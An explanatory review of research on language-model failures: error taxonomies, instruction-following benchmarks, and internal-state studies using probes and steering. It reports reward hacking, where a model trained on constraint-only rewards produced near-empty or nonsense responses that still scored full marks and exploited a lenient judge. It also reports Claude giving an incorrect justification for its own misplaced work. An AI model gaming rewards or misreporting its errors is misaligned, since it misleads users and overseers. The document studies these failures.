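Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied the method to about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets, which was roughly a tenth of all the failures. This produced ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of 17 categories. These were the most common:

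| Category | Share of errors | Models with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 82 |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% | 70 |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 56 |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 56 |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 54 |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | 76 |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% | 53 |

The most common category includes both ignored constraints and answers that cover only part of the question. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, for example, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does, but left out the long list of inactive ingredients. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found such omissions in nearly every model, but point out that researchers have paid little attention to them.

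These are shares of wrong answers only, so the table doesn't show how often models leave something out. A model that rarely fails could have the same 15.6% as one that often fails. The shares also depend on the datasets, which include many medical questions and tests of tool use. The models compared in detail, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, are much older than the strongest models of December 2026.

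ErrorAtlas has no category for contradictions either. If a model's reasoning arrives at one option and the model then selects another, ErrorAtlas counts this as an answer selection error, together with other wrong choices. Answer selection errors make up 4.4% of the total.

Some of the findings depend on how errors are categorized. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that about 44% of the errors on three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning had little to do with reasoning. That figure includes about 22 percentage points of computation errors and five of counting errors. Many researchers would call both of these reasoning failures, which would lower the figure to about 17%.

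### How well ErrorMap's labels hold up

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mostly used another language model, Qwen2.5 72B, to check the results. It accepted about 91% of the explanations of individual errors. To check the categories, they gave it an error and two categories, one chosen by ErrorMap and one chosen at random, and it picked ErrorMap's about 92% of the time. This second test is easy because the random category is often obviously wrong, and guessing would score 50%. A harder test would pair ErrorMap's choice with the most similar category, such as "missing required element" with "incomplete reasoning".

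The labels were less stable when the researchers reworded the prompt that produces them. When they compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, 75 pairs described the same error at different levels of detail, and 25 described different errors. Both labels in a pair may sometimes be correct, because an answer can contain several mistakes, but the label for a single answer is much less dependable than the overall pattern.

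The list of categories was more stable. A rerun with a reworded prompt and a larger sample reproduced 88% of the original categories. A rerun with a smaller model and half the original sample reproduced only 52%, but these included eight of the ten most common. No group of people independently labeled the same errors, so there is no kappa to compare with those from other catalogues.

### A survey of reasoning failures

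Researchers can also catalogue published studies instead of individual responses. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, sorted several hundred papers along two axes. One axis is the kind of reasoning:

- **Informal reasoning** covers intuitive judgments, including those about other people.
- **Formal reasoning** covers logic, mathematics and code.
- **Embodied reasoning** is about the physical world, whether the model works from text, from images or through a robot.

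The other axis is the type of failure. A fundamental failure comes from a model's architecture or training and affects many tasks. An application-specific failure affects one area, such as moral judgment. A robustness failure occurs when a small change to the question changes the result.

Song and colleagues describe the categories on each axis as mutually exclusive, but they often put a failure in two of them. For example, they classify cognitive biases as fundamental failures that also appear as robustness problems. This overlap is hard to avoid because "fundamental" refers to a failure's cause, "application-specific" to where it occurs and "robustness" to how researchers detect it, so one failure can easily fit all three descriptions.

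The survey has no heading for contradiction, so the relevant examples are spread throughout it. Some of them don't meet the definition of contradiction used so far.

| Example | Kind of reasoning | What the model did | A contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Informal | When two people had each worked nine hours, tended to answer "more" if asked whether B worked more than A, and "less" if asked whether B worked less | Yes |
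| Inconsistent norms | Informal | GPT-4 saw no crime in a home security video, but recommended calling the police when asked about that instead | Not necessarily, since calling the police can make sense without clear evidence of a crime |
| Reversal curse | Formal | GPT-4 recalled a fact in one direction but not in the other | No |
| Thrown teddy bear | Embodied | ChatGPT stated that no net force acts on the bear at its highest point, and that gravity accelerates it at 9.8 m/s² | Yes |

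Ignored instructions are similarly scattered, and some appear under cognitive skills, such as the ability to suppress a habit. In one test, Gemini received three multiple-choice questions that each had the answer A. It then chose A (6) for the missing number in 1, 3, 5, _, 9, although the correct answer was B (7).

Newer models have overcome some of the failures in the survey. Song and colleagues report that GPT-3 largely failed tests of working out what other people believe, while GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard ones. Small changes to the stories used in the tests still caused mistakes, but those two models are now old too. Many of the survey's other examples come from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Song and colleagues collected published results instead of rerunning the tests. For most of these failures, the survey therefore can't show whether the strongest models of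 December 2026 still have them.

The survey classifies the reversal curse as a fundamental failure, but training on reversed text has already greatly reduced it. To track such changes, Song and colleagues propose a permanent collection of failures that researchers would retest on each new generation of models.

The number of papers on a failure is also a poor guide to how common that failure is, because researchers tend to study what is easy to test. Song and colleagues acknowledge that researchers study long conversations too little, although these are closer to how people use the models.

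### What individual cases can show

The first collections of failures were mostly examples that people had noticed. Ali Borji's *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) sorted such examples by type a few months after ChatGPT's release. It is now useful mainly as history, because an entry can show that ChatGPT made a certain mistake in early 2023, but today's models have little in common with that version.

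Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, is a recent collection by a single user. Beyer used Claude for legal research on several related lawsuits and began naming the mistakes that kept recurring. More than 80 sessions, totaling over 660 hours, led to a list of 22 patterns. Three of them are about dropped instructions or contradictions:

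- **Prior Decay:** rules from earlier in the conversation gradually lose their hold.
- **Omission Under Complexity:** the model leaves out parts of a complicated task.
- **Cross-Reference Failure:** the model contradicts itself between sections, documents or sessions.

Such a record follows one person's work over hundreds of hours, which benchmarks seldom do, and a user who knows the case files can spot errors that an outsider would miss. Beyer also used the list to predict which mistakes would come next. A few predictions came true, but none of the five predicted sequences, in which one pattern would lead to another, appeared.

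A single verified case proves that a failure can happen, which refutes any claim that it never does. It can't show how common the failure is, because nobody counted the times it could have occurred but didn't. Beyer might have seen Cross-Reference Failure every day or only twice. A case is also weak evidence of what caused the failure. Beyer attributes Cross-Reference Failure to the model's architecture, but a conversation alone can't show whether the cause was the architecture, an unclear request, or chance.

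Beyer was the only person labeling the cases, and wrote the taxonomy with Claude, the model whose mistakes it describes. In one case, Claude saved some work in the wrong folder and, when Beyer pointed this out, gave a coherent but incorrect explanation of why the folder was suitable. Beyer warns that a model may defend its own mistakes when researchers ask it to analyze them. Claude could have done this while helping with the taxonomy. For comparison, Beyer cites MAST, a catalogue of failures in groups of AI agents, which draws on 1,642 recorded runs and reports a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between labelers.

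Jia and colleagues used EvolIF in 2025 to measure something very similar to Prior Decay, although Beyer says that no earlier published work had named or measured the pattern.

A well-recorded case is most useful as the starting point for an experiment. If the record includes the model's version, the date and the whole conversation, other people can repeat the request many times and count both successes and failures. Song and colleagues say that research usually proceeds this way, with a simple test exposing a failure and larger studies then measuring it.

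### One response under three schemes

Suppose a user planning a trip begins a long conversation with the rule "Always include the ticket price." Twenty messages later, the user asks which museum to visit on Sunday. The model recommends one and describes its collection but leaves out the price. The model's reasoning trace covers opening hours but not the rule.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Label |
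|---|---|---|
| ErrorAtlas | Symptom | Missing required element |
| Kariyappa and Suh's three stages | Stage of the process | Identification |
| Beyer's taxonomy | Supposed cause | Prior Decay |

All three labels are reasonable, and changing one detail can change one label but not another. If the trace had included "I need to give the ticket price" and the reply had still omitted the price, the stage would be realization, but the symptom would be the same. If the rule had instead been one of 15 in the latest message, Beyer's label would probably be Omission Under Complexity, with the same symptom.

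The labels also require different evidence. Anyone can identify a symptom from the rule and the reply, so symptom categories are suitable for comparing models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used them to show that Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer computation errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, which would matter to a company choosing between them for numerical work.

Finding the stage at which a model failed requires a reasoning trace, which may be incomplete. Knowing the stage can help developers choose a remedy. For example, repeating the rule might help a model that overlooked it, but is less likely to help one that wrote the rule down and then broke it.

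Supporting a label like Prior Decay requires an experiment, such as asking the museum question many times with the rule twenty messages back and many times with it just before the question. If the price appeared much more often in the second version, distance would be at least part of the cause. Developers need this kind of evidence before they change how they train a model. Users can benefit from Beyer's label without it, because the label reminds them to repeat important rules in a long conversation.

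Under their scheme, Ojewale and colleagues would record that they had observed no failure in the same response if the user no longer cared about the price and rated the conversation 5 out of 5.

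## Theory and measurements inside models that try to explain the failures

Researchers have proposed four main causes of these failures: a tendency to produce text that was common in training, training rewards that measure only part of what the user wants, internal states that change with the wording of a prompt, and internal signals that the model's output doesn't reflect. Testing the last two requires access to the numbers inside a model, so those studies use open-weight models, most of them small.

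### A pull toward likely text

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that a model trained to predict text will do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One of their tests used a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was likely text but only 13% when it was unlikely, although the decoding steps are the same.

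In 2024, they repeated the tests on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely, and it wrote less reasoning in those cases.

Newer results suggest the same thing. In the experiment on negated questions, open-weight models repeated an answer such as "Madrid" more often if it had a high probability to begin with. The low scores on *Inverse IFEval* are also consistent with this, because its instructions require text that training examples rarely contain.

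Some of this apparent bias toward likely text may be sensible guessing. A person who has decoded half of a message will often guess the rest from context, which helps with ordinary sentences but causes errors with strange ones. The same strategy would help a model with most real messages.

The theory's predictions about instructions are less clear, because an instruction changes which text is likely. "Use no commas" should make text without commas more probable, but the theory doesn't specify by how much. Comparing easy constraints with hard ones doesn't separate the effect of probability from that of difficulty. Models avoid a forbidden word far more often than they write sentences whose lengths form a palindrome, but the palindromic pattern is both rarer in ordinary text and harder to produce. The cipher test is convincing because it holds difficulty nearly constant, which tests of instructions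 rarely do.

### Rewards that check only the constraints

In October 2026, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether rewards from constraint checkers lead a model to neglect the task itself. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, on two sets of tasks. The first, IFTrain, was released with IFBench and gives a reward of 1 if the response meets every constraint and 1/256 if it doesn't, whatever the response is about. The second, their own LIFT-Train, has 34,258 document-writing tasks. Most of its reward depends on constraints within the document, including what each section must cover, and an LLM judge checks the content.

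With IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum by step 180, while the median response on held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. One prompt asked for the number of solutions to an equation and required quotation marks nested three deep. The model responded with a long string of nested quotation marks around ascending numbers, up to 427, and got the full reward. Other responses were empty headings or one phrase repeated many times. With LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or more.

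LIFT-Train asks for documents, which tend to be long, so the two sets differ in more than their rewards. To reduce this problem, the researchers also trained a model only on LIFT tasks without outlines, whose prompts and constraints are more like IFTrain's. Its responses didn't shrink either, so the content requirement is the most likely reason, although the topics still differed. The original IFTrain recipe also adjusts the reward with a second model that rates general quality. The reward in this comparison didn't depend on whether a response answered the question, so the full recipe might have done less damage.

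The table shows scores from 0 to 1 before training and at step 180.

| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

Each training set helped mainly on the benchmark that resembles it. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench resemble neither training set, and Goldstein and colleagues emphasize that IFTrain lowered both scores while LIFT-Train raised them. But these changes range from 0.3 to 1.8 points and are reported without margins of error, so some or all of them could be due to chance. It is clearer that a 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench hardly carried over to any other benchmark.

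Transfer was better within LIFT. Training Qwen3 32B only on tasks with outlines raised its score on tasks without outlines from 0.604 to 0.805. Training it only on tasks without outlines raised its score on tasks with outlines from 0.691 to 0.798.

A model can also learn to exploit a judge. When Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators, it accepted 45 of the 78 responses that the annotators had rejected. The same judge supplied both the training reward and the LIFT-Bench score, so part of LIFT-Train's large gain on that benchmark could come from responses that the judge accepts but a person would reject.

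### Internal states that move with the wording

A language model converts its prompt into lists of numbers, one for each token, and updates them in a series of layers. The list at a given layer is called a hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from the last one. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used a standard tool from calculus, the first-order Taylor expansion, to connect changes in the hidden state to changes in the output. Their argument has four steps:

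1. Take two prompts with the same meaning. At some layer, their hidden states differ by Δ*h*.
2. Calculate the gradient *g*, which measures how quickly the log probability of the correct answer changes as each number in the hidden state changes.
3. If the difference between the states is small, the change in log probability is about *g* · Δ*h*, the sum of each number's change times its gradient.
4. This sum can't be larger than the length of *g* times the length of Δ*h*.

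In symbols, the result is

|Δ log *p*| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖

For example, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the two states are 40 apart, the log probability can change by at most 2. The answer's probability could still rise or fall by a factor of e², or about 7.

Liu and Chu calculated this limit for 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they don't group equivalent prompts in this way.

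The argument shows only that large changes in the log probability are possible. If the state moves in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, the log probability stays the same however far the state moves. The approximation in step 3 also requires a small difference, and 70 may not be small enough. The comparison with the image classifier also uses two different scales. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's states to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, but a distance of 70 is possible only without that rescaling. Hidden states in language models often get longer from layer to layer, which increases the distance between two states even if their directions stay the same.

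They also tested whether the distance is a cause by replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's at a chosen layer and letting the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway through and to 0.73 at three quarters. Some reduction is almost guaranteed, because the output depends on the hidden states and the replacement makes them more alike. The experiment shows where the difference passes through the network, but not that the size of that difference is what matters.

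The choice of prompts may also have exaggerated the sensitivity. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last option. When a template ends with the last option, a model might reasonably begin with "The correct answer is", which lowers the probability that the next token is the letter B even if the model would go on to choose B. Hua and colleagues described this scoring problem.

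One prediction does match results from larger models. Typos usually moved the hidden state further than changes in spacing and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved it least. In Brittlebench, word-level changes such as typos also harmed every model in the results more than paraphrases did. The hidden-state paper contradicts itself on another point. Its main text reports that reordering a prompt moves the state further than swapping in synonyms, but its appendix reports the opposite.

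### Combinations of words that stop working together

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured changes in how a model handles a question, without looking at hidden states. They masked some of the question's words and recorded how much the model still favored the correct answer. An interaction is the effect that a set of words has together, beyond the effects of its parts. For example, in "he is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone.

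For two words, the interaction is

*I* = *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither)

where *v* is the log odds of the correct answer. If *v* is 1.5 with both words, 0.2 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand" and 0 with neither, the interaction is 1.2.

In one question, the model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the researchers changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the surrounding template, the model switched from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

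Qin and colleagues scored each model by dividing the change in every strong interaction between the two templates by its average size under them, then averaging the results. An interaction scores 0 if it doesn't change and 2 if its sign changes. Across 50 open-weight models, the averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B to 1.75 for Mistral 7B, so even the most stable model was closer to 2 than to 0. The scale exaggerates the instability, because an interaction that goes from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as one that goes from 0.9 to −0.9.

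Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- **Instruction training.** Almost all the models trained to follow instructions were steadier than the same models before that training.
- **Size.** Within a series, larger models were steadier.
- **Dense design.** Models that use all their parameters for every token were steadier than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. This held even when the two used similar numbers of parameters per token.
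- **Examples in the prompt.** One worked example usually helped most, and further examples added less.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of examples, because adding one to the prompt doesn't change the model. Comparisons between models of different sizes or designs are weaker evidence, because those models may also differ in their training.

All four factors mostly steadied interactions among a few words, which were already the most stable, and did little for interactions among many. Qin and colleagues suggest that simple patterns are easier for models to learn. Arithmetic may also contribute, since the formula for a set of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, and small changes in each can add up to a large change in the total.

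Changes in interactions can't fully explain changes in answers. In the individual cases the paper shows, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. The measure may therefore be better for identifying questions at risk than for predicting which will fail.

### Recognizing a problem without acting on it

A model might also break a rule, or answer an impossible question, despite having the information it needed to do better. Researchers look for such information with probes like the one Cox and colleagues used to predict a model's answers before it had done any reasoning. If a probe can detect from the hidden states whether a prompt bans commas, those states contain information about the ban, but the model may never use it. To test whether the information matters, researchers use steering, as Cox and colleagues did to push a model toward the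 opposite answer as it wrote. Even successful steering shows only that the information can affect the output, because the artificial change may be much larger than any that occurs naturally.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions with no valid answer. For example, some models answer 0 when asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and some answer "True" when asked for the result of a line of Python code that would cause an error. Du and Hu averaged the hidden states for such prompts and for answerable ones, after removing the main ways in which answerable prompts differ from each other. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a prompt whose hidden state lies further along it is more likely to have no valid answer.

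Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a random impossible prompt scored higher along this direction than a random answerable one 94% of the time, measured before the model had written a word. This also held in the six models Du and Hu tested that had no instruction training, so those models had apparently learned the distinction from predicting text alone.

They then compared this direction with the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. The average cosine between the two was 0.087, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Du and Hu conclude that models recognize impossible questions but fail to connect this to their ability to refuse. The low average is not very surprising, since hidden states have thousands of dimensions and most pairs of directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular. A model also has no obvious reason to treat an undefined cotangent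 like a request for help with a crime. A fairer comparison is with a direction built from cases where the model pointed out that a question was invalid. That cosine was 0.40, which is higher but still far from 1.

The steering test added the impossibility direction to Mistral 7B's hidden states while the model answered ordinary questions. The model then treated valid questions as invalid more often than with a random direction of the same strength, by 33 percentage points in mathematics and 35 in code. Subtracting the direction made it stop objecting to impossible questions it had previously objected to, with effects of 38 points in mathematics and 44 in code. In code, doubling the strength of the added direction from its weakest setting left the share of valid questions treated as invalid at 2.1%, and two further doublings raised it to 12.5% and then 35.4%.

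The direction can therefore cause a model to object, at least in Mistral 7B. In the other three models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, strong steering often produced broken text, and in mathematics it failed in both directions for Qwen3 14B. Some samples are small, such as the 27 responses behind the 44-point figure, and language models helped label the results. The main experiment also did not try strengthening the signal on an impossible question that the model had wrongly answered, which is the repair a user would want. A broader test on 16 models did measure reductions in wrong answers, but its method was cruder, and Du and Hu draw no conclusions from it about particular models.

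### Contradictions and ordinary falsehoods

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for a similar signal in statements such as "This sentence is false" and descriptions of an object as both entirely red and not red. Gemma 3 4B had to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It got 55.3% right and called 58 statements paradoxical, including 12 of the 24 direct contradictions and eight of the 17 coherent statements.

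A probe separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, so guessing would score 0.5. The model's own answers scored 0.67 on the same distinction, which suggests that its hidden states held information it didn't use in its answers. But the comparison favors the probe, because Lee trained it for this distinction and picked the best of 35 layers.

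Lee didn't try steering, so this is only evidence of a trace. The study also didn't include statements that are coherent but false, such as "Lima is in Chile", so the probe may have found a signal for statements that can't be true or one for statements that seem wrong in any way. Only the first would help explain why models contradict themselves.

### Internal signals of following an instruction

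Most instructions are possible to follow, and for these the question is whether a model internally represents that it is complying. Heo et al. (2025) found a direction in the hidden states of prompts that predicted whether a model would follow an instruction. The direction generalized to new tasks, and moving the hidden states along it improved compliance. It was related more to a prompt's phrasing than to the instruction's difficulty, so it may partly capture prompt sensitivity. Another study, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that hidden states predicted failure somewhat better than other methods, but not well enough for complex instructions.

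Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, dispute that there is one general signal of compliance. They trained probes to tell compliant responses from non-compliant ones on nine tasks, including word counts, JSON and sentiment, in three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Probes for single tasks averaged 71% to 76% accuracy, depending on the model, while one probe for all tasks averaged 63% to 72%. Removing the information that one task's probe relied on usually did little harm to the accuracy of probes for other tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara call this a causal test, but they did not measure whether the model still followed the instruction.

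They also found that the probes did no better than chance before the response began and became accurate soon afterward. They infer that models monitor their compliance as they write and don't plan it. Their method may have guaranteed this result. Their examples pair one prompt with a correct response and an incorrect one, and some come from existing collections of text. The hidden states before the response depend only on the prompt, so if both responses follow the same prompt, no probe could predict which one comes next. Once the text has begun, a probe may succeed just by detecting a trait of the text, such as rudeness. Heo and colleagues predicted the success of responses that the model wrote itself, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

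Steering gives better evidence that such signals matter. Rocchetti and Ferrara cite two studies from 2025 in which steering improved compliance without further training. *SAIF* (2025) describes a way to steer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then adjust features linked to a particular instruction instead of one general direction.

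Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Li and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning lowered scores on IFEval, also found that it often reduced models' attention to the words of the instruction. This would explain why some models fail to follow a simple rule while they reason. However, something else, such as the greater length of the text, could lower both attention and compliance.

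### Which failures each cause would explain

The table gives one reported failure that each cause would explain and one that it wouldn't.

| Proposed cause | Would explain | Wouldn't explain | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward likely text | Using the ordinary meaning of a symbol that the question has redefined | An agent that writes down a company rule and then breaks it to finish a task | GPT-4 and o1, whose sizes OpenAI hasn't published |
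| Rewards that check only constraints | DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4," to a question that required five numbers | A response that counts six circles and then lists seven | 7 billion parameters for the shrinking responses |
| Internal states that move with the wording | An answer that turns wrong after a rephrasing | A standing instruction that fades over 50 turns though nobody rewords it | 4 billion for hidden states, 72 billion for interactions |
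| Signals that a model doesn't act on | Gemma 4 31B missing a conflict between instructions that it could identify when asked | A text with the wrong number of words because the model miscounted | 70 billion for probes, 14 billion for the main steering test |

The internal measurements are the hardest to generalize from. Prompt sensitivity tends to fall with size, so measurements of hidden states in a 4-billion-parameter model may overstate the problem in a large one. Mixture-of-experts designs increase it, however, and some of the largest open-weight models use them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Du and Hu's probes worked about equally well from 24 to 70 billion parameters, which makes it more plausible that larger models also recognize impossible questions. Steering is less certain to work on them, because it already gave mixed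 results in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.
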